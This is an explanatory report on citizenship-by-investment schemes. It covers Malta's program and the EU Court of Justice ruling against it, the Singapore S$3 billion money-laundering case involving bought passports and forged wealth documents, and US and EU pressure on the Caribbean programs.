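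"Residence" therefore meant holding a residence card and having an address. *Passport Papers*, a summary by the cross-border journalism fund IJ4EU, describes rented flats well below the expected standard and several that did not exist, including some in a fictitious building called Vista Point.

Applicants also had to show "genuine links" to Malta, and a leaked document set out a points system for measuring these links. Each day in the country earned 15 points, a rented flat 60, a charitable donation 50, and a bank account or a club membership 10 each. The pass mark was 220 and the target 250. A client who rented a flat, gave to one charity, opened an account and joined a club could reach 220 by spending six days on the island.

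Henley said it did not recognise the document and that nobody had used it with clients or the authorities. Cardona, however, confirmed that the points system existed and said the agency had developed it in discussion with "the concessionaire" (Henley). His account is more believable, since he had little to gain by admitting this. He defended the system as a way to treat applicants consistently and leave an audit trail.

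As other evidence of their links to Malta, applicants submitted gym memberships, newspaper subscriptions and tickets to a dolphin show. Their letters explaining why they wanted to become Maltese often used similar phrases, which suggests that somebody else wrote them. According to IJ4EU, Henley advised clients to "do the bare minimum". Henley & Partners replied in its *On the Record Statement* (2021) that it was proud of having raised hundreds of millions of euros for Malta without adding to the country's debt.

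The averages cover only the applicants in the leaked files, who may not have been typical. But Malta told the Court that the 2020 scheme required applicants to be in the country only twice, once to give biometric data for the residence card and once to swear the oath of allegiance.

Short visits weakened the vetting too, because two weeks and a rental contract left the authorities almost entirely dependent on documents and hired investigators.

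### Four tiers of checks

Those documents and investigators were better than most in the Caribbean and Pacific. The agency searched international databases, obtained clearance from the Maltese police, checked the applicant's own papers, and commissioned reports from at least two international due diligence firms working separately. Malta therefore ordered duplicate reports for every application, whereas the FATF/OECD had suggested doing so occasionally. The main applicant paid €15,000 for due diligence, compared with US$10,000 in St Kitts.

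Under the 2020 scheme, the agency also vetted people before declaring them eligible, then updated the check a year or more later when they applied for citizenship. A similar second check would probably have caught Khiti in Vanuatu, whose trouble became public after he applied.

Malta also turned many more people away. Under the 2014 scheme, 662 of the 2,296 applications with a recorded outcome (29 percent) ended without approval. The share rose from 14 percent in 2016 to 51 percent in 2021, but by then the scheme had closed to new applicants and the remaining files may have been the difficult ones. Under the 2020 scheme, 49 of the 213 eligibility decisions in 2024 (23 percent) went against the applicant.

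These figures combine refusals with withdrawals, and some people withdraw because they change their minds. They are also shares of decisions, not of applications received. The rejection rate was at most 12 percent of the 409 applications received in 2024, still far above Vanuatu's 1.4 percent. Also in 2024, the agency reported 16 cases of suspected money laundering to Malta's financial intelligence unit.

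Carmel De Gabriele, the regulator who published these numbers, offered little independent protection. His staff read each file after the minister had decided. By the end of 2024 he had never disagreed with a decision, and he had rejected all 74 review requests he had completed. Most of the faults he described were missing documents, such as five written promises to keep a home for five years.

De Gabriele, the scheme's regulator, was also badly informed about what happened to buyers later. His office stated in its report that the agency had never told it about a revocation in any year up to 2024. In his foreword to the report, dated October 2025, he wrote that six people had lost citizenship gained through investment and that the process was well advanced for four more, so he may have learned the totals in 2025.

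### Buyers later sanctioned or convicted

The Financial Times published the fullest list of doubtful approvals on 27 April 2025, two days before the judgment. It found 16 people who held or were close to public office when they bought citizenship, or who were later sanctioned or convicted, according to MaltaToday's *Seven Russians targeted by Western sanctions obtained Maltese citizenship through investment*. Seven were sanctioned over Russia's war in Ukraine.

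The EU itself sanctioned one of the seven, the Russian businessman Albert Avdolyan, in February 2025 for his close association with the state arms corporation Rostec. He had become a Maltese citizen in 2015, along with his wife and four children. Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned Russians hold 'golden' Maltese passports, FT reports* describes how the family met the residence rule largely through hotel stays that Henley arranged. His passport partly protects him from the EU travel ban, because such bans do not require a member state to refuse entry to its own citizens.

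A database search in 2015 could not have found a sanction imposed in 2025. Similarly, vetting Evgeniya Bernova could not have revealed the United States' later accusation that she illegally exported equipment with military uses to Russian government buyers. United24 Media's *Malta Sold Passports to Sanctioned Russians Through Golden Visa Program* quotes her reply that she had gone through a "thorough and multi-level vetting process".

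Pavel Melnikov, a Russian property investor, bought St Kitts citizenship in 2012 and Maltese citizenship in 2015. Finnish police raided his company in 2018, and a Finnish court convicted him of aggravated tax and accounting fraud in early 2025. He denies the charges. Malta has revoked his citizenship.

Semen Kuksov, the son of a former Russian oil executive, and his father became Maltese citizens in 2022, weeks before Malta stopped accepting Russians. OCCRP reported that he began laundering cash for criminals soon afterwards. British investigators said he and an associate had moved more than €14 million in 74 days. A British court sentenced him to five years and seven months in prison in February 2024. Malta began revoking his citizenship later that year and finished in 2025, according to MaltaToday's *Government revokes Maltese citizenship of Russian money launderer Semen Kuksov*. Nobody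 has accused his father of wrongdoing, and the father appears to have kept his citizenship.

Malta can revoke purchased citizenship without a conviction if the holder breaks a material condition, threatens national security or seriously harms the country's interests. The chairman of Vanuatu's Citizenship Commission said he could not act without a conviction. In March 2024 the United States sanctioned Tal Dilian, an Israeli former intelligence officer who ran the spyware company Intellexa, and Malta announced within days that it would strip him of his citizenship. The government did not confirm how he had obtained it, but according to the Times of Malta it was probably through the 2014 scheme.

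IMI Daily's *Malta Moves to Strip Citizenship From Sanctioned Israeli Spyware CEO* explains that the minister can revoke citizenship for acts against public policy or security only if they take place within seven years of the grant. The law also forbids leaving someone stateless. Avdolyan's seven years ended in 2022, so Malta could not revoke his citizenship on this ground for later conduct.

Sources differ on the number of revocations. The European Commission said Malta had withdrawn two passports because of sanctions, according to a Spiegel report relayed by Charter97. In April 2025 Transparency International knew of only one confirmed revocation, Melnikov's, and six months later the regulator counted six. Malta evidently does not publicise every case. By the regulator's count, the government revoked the citizenship of only six of some 6,000 buyers and relatives, but this doesn't show how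 many people it should not have approved.

### *Commission v Malta*

The Commission told Malta in April 2020 that its sale of citizenship might breach EU law, opened formal proceedings that October, and took Malta to court over its 2020 scheme in March 2023. The EU treaties do not mention selling citizenship, so the case depended on what two broad provisions imply.

Article 20 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) makes every national of a member state an EU citizen and sets out the rights of EU citizens. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) requires "sincere cooperation", which means member states must help one another carry out the EU's tasks and must not jeopardise its objectives.

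The Commission accepted that Malta decides who is Maltese. But each decision also creates an EU citizen whom 26 other countries must accept automatically. The Commission argued that these countries agreed to this on the understanding that every member grants nationality only to people with a "genuine link" to the country. In its view, granting nationality systematically, for a fixed price, to people without such a link abused their trust. The Commission did not define a genuine link, but said that actual residence was one way to show it. It also said the link had to exist when nationality was granted, because a new citizen could immediately leave Malta for another EU country.

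Malta replied that no treaty contained such a rule. When the member states created EU citizenship in 1992, they declared that national law alone would settle who was a national of each country. Malta argued that judges should therefore step in only if a country's policy amounted to a serious, general and systematic breach of EU values. Otherwise, it warned, the Commission could review every country's naturalisation law against a standard it could not define. Malta also denied selling citizenship, arguing that its procedure had eleven steps, the minister could refuse anyone, and applicants could build ties with the country over time.

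Advocate General Anthony Collins, whose role was to give the Court independent advice before it ruled, agreed with Malta in October 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-181/23* (2024), he reasoned that the Commission had to prove that an EU rule required a genuine link, and he found no such rule. He noted that the member states had chosen not to pool their power over nationality. They have a duty to recognise one another's citizens out of respect for each state's sovereignty, so Collins thought it illogical to use that duty to limit the same sovereignty.

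#### The Court's reasoning

On 29 April 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, sitting as a Grand Chamber of 13 judges, ruled against Malta. It did so without adopting the Commission's genuine link test. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. Member states set their own conditions for nationality, but settled case law requires them to respect EU law in doing so. The treaties make no exception for granting it.
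2. Under Article 20 TFEU, nationality brings EU citizenship, the "fundamental status" of member states' nationals, with rights that hold good across the Union.
3. Nationality rests on a "special relationship of solidarity and good faith" between a state and its people, with rights and duties on both sides. The rights of EU citizens rest on it too.
4. The other members recognise each new citizen because they trust that this relationship exists.
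5. A state that grants nationality essentially in exchange for predetermined payments or investments manifestly disregards the relationship. It breaks the others' trust, and so breaches both Article 20 TFEU and Article 4(3) TEU.

The judges then asked whether Malta's scheme was such an exchange. Three of its five main conditions were payments: the contribution, the home and the donation. The fourth was a period of residence, which required very little physical presence and which a buyer could shorten by paying €150,000. Ordinary applicants had to live in Malta for the whole year before applying and for at least four of the six years before that. Malta said that successful investors had been present throughout their residence, but it offered only a few examples, and its rules did not require this. Authorised agents advertised the right to live and work in 27 countries.

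The fifth condition was vetting, and the judges' reasoning on it matters well beyond Malta. They held that the checks served to identify people too risky to accept, whatever they paid. Checks could narrow the group of buyers, but the scheme still sold citizenship. The judges did not find the checks weak, and the scheme would have been just as unlawful if it had never admitted a criminal.

De Gabriele missed this when he complained in his foreword that the Court had failed to appreciate Malta's "incomparable process of due diligence". Some of the scheme's opponents have also misread the ruling. IJ4EU cites the Court's several references to the Passport Papers as evidence of the investigation's influence, but the judges held that the Commission could not rely on the leaked files because they concerned the 2014 scheme. The judges' conclusion also did not depend on the cases of Avdolyan or Kuksov.

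### The dispute over the ruling

Much of the legal criticism came before the judgment. *Concise, Clear, and Convincing* (2024), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, supported Collins and said that the case against Malta stood on "shaky grounds", partly because it relied on a "dubious" 1955 judgment by the International Court of Justice. That judgment held that Guatemala need not recognise the Liechtenstein citizenship of a German-born businessman with hardly any ties to Liechtenstein. The EU judges avoided this weakness by leaving the 1955 case out of their reasoning.

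The judges may only have moved the problem. The retired judge Alper Ali Riza, who supported the outcome, wrote in the Cyprus Mail article *Malta and the EU’s definitive ruling on golden passports* that the Court took a different route from the Commission but "arrived at the same destination". The phrase about solidarity and good faith comes from a 1980 case, where it explained which public jobs a state could reserve for its own nationals. In 2025 the Court used it to limit whom a state could make a citizen, a large step that the treaties do not spell out.

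The main reply is that if Malta had won, any member state could have sold an unlimited number of people the right to live in the other 26 and kept all the money, as Transparency International pointed out. Verfassungsblog's *Dismissing the Genuine Link by Disregarding Constitutional Principles* (2024) had urged the judges not to follow Collins. The lawyer Simon Cox argued in Verfassungsblog's *EU Citizenship Should Not Be Sold* (2025) that even if a country may sell its own citizenship, it may not sell the EU's. He also raised the possibility of separating the two, so that buyers would become Maltese but not EU citizens, an idea the Court did not take up.

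*On Mutual Recognition and the Possibilities of a “Single European Polity”*, an article on Collins's opinion, is probably right that if every member must automatically recognise a nationality, it is logical for EU law to have some influence over how members grant it, but that little legal material supports that conclusion. The ruling is easier to defend as a sensible rule for a union without internal borders than as a reading of what its members agreed in 1992.

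The judges condemned an institutionalised scheme with predetermined payments, so the ruling may not cover a one-off grant of citizenship to a favoured billionaire, even though such a grant has fewer safeguards than the scheme Malta had to close.

### After the sale ended

The Government of Malta (2025) said on the day of the judgment that it respected the decision and would change its rules to comply. Malta ended the scheme in July 2025, according to IMI Daily's *Malta Revokes Citizenship of Convicted Money Launderer*.

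Citizenship by merit had existed alongside the investment route, and the regulator's office is now named after "exceptional merit". Under the rules in force in 2024, applicants needed eight months' residence, two sponsors, and proof of an exceptional service or the backing of a designated body. An evaluation board then assessed them for the minister. Only four people applied that year. Of the 13 files the regulator examined, 11 concerned sport and two medicine. The 2020 law had also named investors and entrepreneurs among those whose contributions could count as exceptional. A grant to one of them could be lawful, but if a set payment decided the result, Malta would again be selling citizenship.

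The people who had already bought citizenship kept it. The government said that decisions under both schemes "remain valid", as quoted in *Case Note* by the Maltese law firm Ganado Advocates. The Court declared that Malta had broken its obligations and ordered it to pay the costs, but did not order it to undo those decisions (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-181/23*, 2025). The buyers remain EU citizens in late 2026, except for the few whom Malta has stripped of citizenship individually, and other member states must still recognise them. The government's assurance did not cover applicants still waiting for a decision. There were probably many of them, since the agency received 409 eligibility applications in 2024 and decided 213.

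If the Commission concludes that Malta has not complied, it can bring a second case and ask for fines. Campaigners also want Malta to deal with the residence permits it sells to investors. In *EU Court of Justice puts an end to harmful citizenship-by-investment schemes* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025), Matthew Caruana Galizia, the journalist's son and director of the foundation, called for that to come next. The judgment gives the campaigners little help, because a residence permit does not make anyone an EU citizen.

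## Singapore: bought passports shown to banks

A case in Singapore concerns what happens after citizenship is granted, when people use bought passports to open bank accounts. On 15 August 2023, more than 400 police officers raided homes across Singapore and arrested nine men and one woman from Fujian, a province in south-eastern China. The police suspected them of laundering money from scams and illegal online gambling abroad. In the homes they found cash, gold bars, luxury watches and passports that appeared to come from seven countries, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Ten Foreign Nationals To Be Charged For Offences Including Forgery* (2023).

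The police first seized or froze about S$1 billion in assets. The total later grew to S$3 billion (US$2.3 billion) in what prosecutors called Singapore's largest money laundering case, according to Cheah's *S$3 billion anti-money laundering bust wraps up* (2024). All ten defendants pleaded guilty in 2024. The sentences and forfeitures below come from the Singapore Police Force's *Tenth Person Sentenced For Forgery And Money Laundering Offences* (2024). The arrest statement identifies the defendants by age and nationality instead of name, which is enough to match each passport to a defendant.

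| Defendant | Nationality, according to police | Other passports found | Prison sentence | Forfeited (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su Jianfeng | Vanuatu | China | 17 months | 179 |
| Vang Shuiming | Turkey | China, Vanuatu | 13 months and 6 weeks | 179 |
| Su Haijin | Cyprus | China, Cambodia | 14 months | 165 |
| Lin Baoying | China | Dominica, Turkey | 15 months | 154 |
| Zhang Ruijin | China | St Kitts and Nevis | 15 months | 118 |
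| Su Baolin | Cambodia | China | 14 months | 65 |
| Wang Dehai | Cyprus | China, Cambodia | 16 months | 49 |
| Chen Qingyuan | Cambodia | China, Dominica | 15 months | 21 |
| Wang Baosen | China | Vanuatu | 13 months | 8 |
| Su Wenqiang | Cambodia | China | 13 months | 6 |

The prison terms were short, but the ten lost about S$944 million, more than 90 percent of the assets linked to them. Another 17 suspects were outside Singapore. By November 2024, 15 of them had agreed to surrender about S$1.85 billion and Singapore had barred them from returning, according to OCCRP's *Singapore Recovers Billions of Dollars in Money Laundering Case* (2024).

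The table probably leaves out some passports. Surak counts six defendants with Cambodian citizenship and five with Vanuatu's, while the police list shows five and three. The sixth defendant with Cambodian citizenship is probably Lin, who paid agents US$290,000 for Cambodian and Dominican passports, according to Cheah. She had never visited Dominica before she got its passport. A prosecutor told the court that Su Haijin might have passports from up to five countries. His phone held a photo of a St Lucia passport in the name Su Junjie, which he had not mentioned to the police, according to *Man who jumped from bungalow in money laundering case*.

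### What the customers told their banks

Financial institutions and companies gave the first signs of the network when they filed suspicious transaction reports in 2021, according to Singapore Law Watch's *$3b money laundering case*. The police also received information that people were using suspected forgeries to explain the money in their Singapore accounts. The police account of how the investigation began does not mention anyone suspecting a passport.

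In 2021, Vang Shuiming had HK$299 million (S$51.8 million) sent from Indonesia to his Citibank account, according to The Star's *S$3bil money laundering case* (2024). When Citibank asked about the money, he sent documents through his relationship manager at the bank, claiming that all of it was his own. He also answered a Citibank query with a forged statement from a Chinese bank where he had no account, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Sixth Man Sentenced For Forgery And Money Laundering Offences* (2024).

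Two other institutions, the Swiss private bank Julius Baer and the Singapore brokerage UOB Kay Hian, asked Vang how he had become rich. He said he owned three profitable companies in China and gave both institutions forged accounts. After his arrest he told the police that his money came from a loan business in China, then said instead that it came from gambling winnings and property in the Philippines.

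Su Jianfeng received two payments totalling S$1,999,940 in his Maybank account in December 2020. When Maybank asked about them, he produced a contract for the sale of an apartment in the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. An acquaintance had forged it on his instructions. The police found that he had in fact earned a share of the profits from an illegal gambling business, where he helped with advertising and managed workers.

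In 2020 Lin also gave CIMB, a Malaysian bank, and UOB Kay Hian forged sale agreements for two Macau properties she had never owned, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Woman Sentenced For Forgery And Money Laundering Offences In Anti-Money Laundering Probe* (2024). Her partner, Zhang Ruijin, faced charges of giving CIMB two other forged Macau sale agreements and a loan agreement with a Hong Kong company, according to Singapore Law Watch's *$3 billion money laundering case*.

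In their statements on Vang, Su Jianfeng and Lin, the police do not say which passport each of them showed to which bank. Vang's charge sheets list him as Turkish, so he may well have given the banks that nationality. He told two institutions that his fortune came from China and sent a third a Chinese bank statement, so all three had good reason to check Chinese records, whatever passport he showed.

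His name could have made that search harder. Singapore Law Watch's *$3b money laundering accused gets 6 new charges* notes that he is also known as Wang Shuiming. The Turkish alphabet has no "w", so the spelling "Vang" may come from his Turkish papers. A bank that searched only for "Vang" could have missed records under "Wang", though searching for his name in Chinese characters would have avoided the problem.

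### Work passes and companies

All ten lived in Singapore, which helped them at the banks. Surak explains in *A Golden Ticket* that they had Employment Passes, which Singapore issues to foreign professionals, or passes for employees' dependants. They did not buy their residence permits through an investor program. A foreigner can set up a company and have it hire them. If the company is registered in Singapore, the government usually processes the pass application within two to three weeks. Surak writes that some of the companies had no substantial operations, and that opening a bank account is relatively easy once someone has a permit.

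Some of the permit paperwork was also false. Su Baolin told the Ministry of Manpower that his wife would work for a company called SG-Gree, although she did not intend to. Su Wenqiang had a forged Chinese marriage document to support an application for a dependant's pass. Su Haijin faced three counts of making false declarations under the law on foreign workers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man Sentenced For Resisting Arrest* (2024). The court took these into account when sentencing him for other offences.

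A local company and a work pass can reassure a bank more than a new passport does, because they give the customer an address, a job and an apparent reason to bank in Singapore. Stricter vetting in Vanuatu or Dominica would not have been enough to keep the ten out of Singapore's banks, because people from Fujian can apply for an Employment Pass with a Chinese passport.

### What a bank must establish

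Anti-money-laundering rules for banks are similar in most financial centres. A bank must identify the customer, check the identity against a reliable document, find the beneficial owner if the customer is a company or is acting for somebody else, and understand what the account is for. If it considers the customer high-risk, it must also establish the source of wealth and look for evidence that supports the customer's explanation. After opening the account, it must watch for transactions that do not fit what it knows about the customer and report suspicious ones to the financial intelligence unit.

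A passport mainly helps a bank check a customer's identity. Even if Vang's Turkish passport was genuine and Vang was its rightful holder, it gave Citibank no evidence of where HK$299 million had come from.

Nationality also affects how closely a bank checks a customer. Banks usually combine it with other facts, such as residence, occupation and expected payments, into a risk rating. Customers with a low rating get routine checks, while those with a high rating should have to prove far more. If a bank records only a customer's newest nationality, it may base the rating on the wrong country or miss a sanctions link, as the US Treasury warned in 2014.

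A bought nationality can also raise a customer's risk rating. A bank that uses the EU's money-laundering list, which includes Vanuatu, should pay more attention to a Vanuatu passport. The purchase is a reason to ask why the customer wanted another citizenship. Many people have an innocent answer, such as easier travel, but may still avoid the subject. A Chinese customer, for example, could fear trouble at home because China does not recognise dual nationality.

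Because the passport shows the customer's birthplace, an employee can ask, without waiting for the customer to bring it up, how they became a citizen of Vanuatu, which other passports they hold, and what names they have used.

### The bankers and the fines

Vang, Su Haijin and Su Baolin were all clients of the same Citibank relationship manager, Wang Qiming. In December 2020, Wang helped Su Baolin sell about 1.5 million units of USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar. The two agreed that a remittance company would pay the proceeds into Su Baolin's Standard Chartered account in several instalments to make the money look more legitimate, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Former Bank Relationship Manager Linked To $3 Billion Anti-Money Laundering Case Sentenced* (2025). While trying to leave Singapore, Wang also falsely told an immigration officer that he had lost his passport.

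Wang pleaded guilty to four of the ten charges against him, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, according to finews.asia's *Ex-Citi Banker Sentenced in Singapore Laundering Scandal*. His sentence was longer than that of any of the ten convicted launderers. His lawyers argued that he had not personally benefited from the laundered money and that Citibank had lost nothing directly, according to Swissinfo's *Ex-Citi Banker Gets Longest Sentence in Singapore Launder Case*.

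A day later, a court sentenced Liu Kai, a former Julius Baer relationship manager, to four months for using a forged document. Lin had asked him in August 2020 to help her open an account with the bank in Switzerland, according to the Singapore Police Force. As of the month of his sentencing, Wang and Liu were the only financial professionals Singapore had charged over the case.

Most of the failures regulators found were careless rather than criminal. On 4 July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025), or MAS, which regulates the country's banks, announced penalties totalling S$27.45 million on nine institutions. All nine had missed, or failed to follow up properly, serious discrepancies or warning signs in what customers said about their wealth. The last column of the table lists what else MAS found at each institution.

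| Institution | Penalty (S$ million) | Other failings |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | 5.8 | Risk ratings; flagged transactions |
| United Overseas Bank (UOB) | 5.6 | Flagged transactions; follow-up after reporting a customer |
| UBS | 3.0 | Flagged transactions |
| UOB Kay Hian | 2.85 | Risk ratings; flagged transactions; follow-up after reporting a customer |
| Citi | 2.6 | Risk ratings; flagged transactions |
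| Julius Baer | 2.4 | Risk ratings; flagged transactions |
| Blue Ocean Invest | 2.4 | Risk ratings |
| Trident Trust | 1.8 | Flagged transactions |
| LGT Bank | 1.0 | Flagged transactions |

Eight of the nine institutions failed to review transactions properly after their own systems had flagged them as suspicious. Some payments were unusually large, and others did not fit what the institution knew about the customer. UOB and UOB Kay Hian filed suspicious transaction reports on some customers but then did not take adequate steps, such as closer monitoring, to limit the risk. In some cases, institutions had no evidence for significant parts of a customer's supposed wealth.

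MAS said that most of the institutions had suitable rules but applied them poorly or inconsistently. Blue Ocean Invest, an investment firm in its first three years, was an exception because its managers had not developed adequate controls, such as searches of customers' names, as the business grew. MAS banned the firm's chief executive from the financial industry for six years and three colleagues for three to five years. It publicly reprimanded five people at UOB and Trident Trust and privately reprimanded nine others.

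The fines equal about 0.9 percent of the S$3 billion in the case. Part of Credit Suisse's fine, the largest, was for unrelated accounts belonging to American customers. CIMB, Maybank and Standard Chartered, which received forged documents or suspicious payments from the defendants, are not among the institutions fined. MAS described the July penalties as the end of its action against institutions with a material connection to the case.

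### How much the passports mattered

In its statement, MAS said that five institutions gave customers the wrong risk ratings, but it did not mention passports or nationality. A bought passport may have helped Vang or Su Jianfeng get a lower rating, but MAS has published nothing to support that.

Lin, Zhang and Wang Baosen, the defendants whom police call Chinese, forfeited about S$280 million between them, almost 30 percent of the total from all ten. If they banked as Chinese citizens, they held very large sums without using a second nationality. But they may have shown some banks their other passports, so the comparison with the other defendants is only suggestive.

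The forged documents are easier to connect to the banking than the passports are. When a bank asked about an unexplained payment, the customer answered with a fake contract, bank statement or set of accounts. The bank could have exposed the lie by independently checking the Macau sales or Vang's companies, whatever passport the customer held. If it accepted the forged documents, it would have been fooled even if it knew about every passport.

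The false evidence of wealth and the failure to examine it probably did much more than the passports to help the ten use banks in Singapore. The companies and work passes probably also helped more than the passports, because they let the ten live there and made their accounts look normal.

This case can't establish how often identity laundering works. The police found these people partly through forged papers and suspicious payments, so the case is bound to contain many of both. They might never have noticed someone whose new nationality hid a criminal record and who had convincing documents for the money.

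Prosecutors argued that Su Haijin's passports would let him leave Singapore easily. The courts refused bail to all ten defendants because they were likely to flee and had weak ties to the country.

### What banks must now do about investor citizens

Some banks responded to clients' nationality before MAS had finished examining the banks themselves. The Online Citizen, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Singapore banks heighten scrutiny on Chinese-origin clients with multiple passports* that by September 2023 they were reviewing Chinese-born clients with investment-linked passports, and that one international bank was closing accounts. Closing accounts by nationality is quick, but it harms honest passport buyers and would miss a customer who shows only a Chinese passport. MAS instead told institutions to compare their controls with its published expectations and the industry's guidance, particularly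 on corroborating a customer's source of wealth.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, deals with nationality more directly. When a bank identifies a person, it must record all their names, their place and date of birth, and their "nationalities", in the plural. A bank opening an account for someone like Vang would have to record any Chinese or Vanuatu citizenship he still held as well as his Turkish one, though he could lie about them.

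The regulation also has a special rule for people from outside the EU who are applying for residence in a member state in return for an investment. The bank must gather more information about them, including the source of their funds and wealth, get a senior manager's approval for the relationship, and monitor it more closely. The investment can include buying or renting property, donating to a public cause or paying into the state budget.

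This rule covers applicants for residence, not people who have already bought citizenship. A bank in Paris does not automatically apply the extra checks to a businessman with a St Kitts passport unless he is also applying for an investor's residence permit. The bank has to decide whether his wealth, business and connections to other countries make him high-risk. Someone who bought a Maltese passport before 2025 is an EU citizen and falls outside the rule, but the bank must still ask about any other nationality.

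## EU and US pressure on the Caribbean programs

The United States and the European Union have strong influence over the five Caribbean countries that sell citizenship (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia) because people there rely on both for travel, trade and banking. In 2023 the United States asked the five governments to improve their checks on buyers. By 2026 the EU wanted them to stop selling citizenship, however good their checks were.

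### Common rules

In February 2023 the five governments and the US Treasury agreed on six principles for the programs. According to the European Commission's *Eighth Report under the Visa Suspension Mechanism* (2025), the governments undertook to:

- recognise one another's refusals
- interview every applicant, by video if necessary
- have their financial intelligence units carry out extra checks
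- commission an independent audit of each program every year
- recover passports they had revoked
- suspend applications from nationals of certain countries

Most of these measures address real weaknesses the programs had. The audits could be especially useful because they might show outsiders how well the checks work, but only if governments publish the results.

The five programs have each applied the last principle with a different list of barred nationalities. All five bar Russians and Belarusians, and all but Dominica bar North Koreans without exception. Four bar Iranians, but Dominica does not. Three bar Afghans. St Kitts bars Iraqis, while Dominica bars only those from the north of Iraq. No program bars Syrians, who made up 531 of the successful applicants in 2024 in the four countries that reported nationalities. An Iranian can therefore apply directly to Dominica, and the agreement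 to recognise refusals will not prevent this, because the other four programs will have had no application to refuse.

The five Caribbean countries next addressed prices, setting a minimum investment of US$200,000 in a March 2024 memorandum of agreement. A shared minimum stops the islands from undercutting one another, which would leave them less to spend on checking applicants. But it works only if buyers pay it, and the investors who lost their St Kitts citizenship in 2025 had not paid the minimum.

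The memorandum also committed the five governments to share information, regulate agents and their marketing, and create a regional authority. In August 2025 the governments told the Commission that they had established this authority, the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (ECCIRA). Its draft treaty covers annual caps, residence, biometrics and background checks. In their summary for the Commission, the governments also mentioned enforcement powers and funding for the regional vetting centre, the JRCC.

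The same office sells citizenship and vets the buyers, a conflict of interest that the six principles did not address but a regional regulator could ease. A cap on passport sales might also help. If demand exceeds the cap, a government gains nothing by approving a doubtful applicant, because it can sell to a better one instead. Requiring residence after approval is less useful for vetting, since officials have already made their decision before any residence begins.

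The authority has had little time to show whether it is effective. In late November 2026, the St Kitts government still described ECCIRA's monitoring in the future tense.

None of this persuaded the European Commission. It noted in its report that the US Treasury's concerns were about money laundering, not visa policy, which suggested that reforms designed to satisfy the Treasury would not resolve the EU's complaint. The reforms also failed to satisfy the rest of the US government.

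### American entry restrictions

In June 2025 a leaked State Department memo listed 36 countries that might face travel restrictions, including four of the five Caribbean countries that sell citizenship, all but Grenada. President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10998 on 16 December 2025. It imposed partial restrictions on two of those four, Dominica and Antigua and Barbuda, from 1 January 2026.

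Their citizens can no longer get immigrant visas or visas for business, tourism, study or exchange visits. Consular officers must also shorten the validity of most other visas as far as the law allows. Anyone who already had a valid visa can keep using it, and the restrictions do not apply to US permanent residents.

Antigua and Dominica were among 15 countries new to the partial list. Trump cited the share of visitors who overstayed their visas for the other 13, along with other problems such as terrorism in a few cases. His only stated reason for including Antigua and Dominica was that each "has historically had CBI without residency", according to the White House's *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals*.

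Trump argued in the proclamation's opening pages that someone from a country under US travel restrictions could avoid them by buying citizenship in a second country and applying for an American visa with the new passport. He also cited findings by US law enforcement and the State Department that buyers could use such programs to hide their identity and assets, and to evade travel or banking restrictions.

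It is reasonable to worry that people barred from the United States will buy a second passport to get around the restrictions, but the US proclamation leaves that route open. Its restrictions do not apply to dual nationals who travel on a passport from an unlisted country. The United States has suspended entry for Syrians, but a Syrian who buys a passport from St Kitts, which is not listed, can still apply for a visa with it. Dominica is listed, but a Chinese buyer of its citizenship can apply with a Chinese passport. Most people born in Dominica have only one passport, so the restrictions affect them more than they affect the buyers.

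A Syrian who buys Caribbean citizenship still needs a US visa, and the consular officer deciding whether to approve it can ask about the birthplace in the passport. Even before the proclamation, the United States therefore had a check on these buyers that Europe lacks when it admits them without a visa.

It is also unclear why Trump chose these two countries, since St Kitts and St Lucia had also been in the leaked memo and had sold citizenship without requiring residence. Trump wrote that publishing more of his reasons would seriously damage national security.

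VI Consortium reported that Prime Minister Gaston Browne of Antigua was "deeply disappointed" and said the complaint about residence did not reflect "the present reality of our laws". Charles reported in *U.S. travel ban expands to include two Caribbean countries* that the country's ambassador also disputed it. This argument is hard for Antigua to win because the complaint includes the word "historically", and changing the law doesn't alter the fact that the country used to sell passports to people who never lived there.

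#### Changes in 2026

The Secretary of State must advise the president every 180 days on whether to keep, change or lift the restrictions, so countries can get off the list. In the same proclamation, Trump lifted the suspension of visitor and student visas for Turkmenistan, which had improved its identity records and shared more information.

Dominica hoped for similar treatment. Jamaica Observer's *Dominica PM urges US to reconsider visa restriction ‘at soonest opportunity’* (2026) reports Prime Minister Roosevelt Skerrit's recollection that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had indicated in February 2026 that Washington would review the policy by June. Skerrit was still waiting as of 2 July. He said the restrictions had affected Dominicans who needed medical treatment or wanted to study in the United States.

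US policy was mixed. In the same month as Rubio's remark, the US Treasury withdrew its 2014 warning to banks about St Kitts passports. Then, on 3 August, the government made permanent a trial scheme that can require visitor visa applicants to post a refundable bond of US$5,000 to US$20,000. The bond is meant to ensure that visitors go home, and the consular officer sets the amount.

*Trump Administration Makes Visa Bond Programme Permanent; Two Caribbean Nations Included* (Abel, 2026) names Antigua and Dominica as the Caribbean Community members affected. Jamaica Observer's *Four Caribbean countries affected as US$20,000 Visa Bond programme made permanent* (2026) also includes Grenada, and Cuba from outside the bloc, among the 50 countries listed. The bond may matter most in Grenada because the proclamation has not suspended visitor visas there. Many ordinary Grenadians cannot spare US$20,000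 for a few weeks, although someone who has paid US$200,000 for a passport probably can.

Browne wrote to Trump that summer to ask for a review of both measures, and Antigua's embassy sent Rubio a diplomatic note. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Antigua and Barbuda seeks US review of visa restrictions and bond programme* (2026), the government cited stricter residence rules for buyers, cooperation with the US Department of Homeland Security on biometrics, and a US visa overstay rate of just over 1 percent among Antiguans.

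Antigua also pointed out that it accepts its citizens when the United States deports them, and said it was willing to help with deportees from other countries within its capacity. Although deportations are unrelated to vetting passport buyers, Trump had written in the proclamation that the restrictions were meant partly to obtain cooperation from foreign governments, and Antigua evidently thought this help might count.

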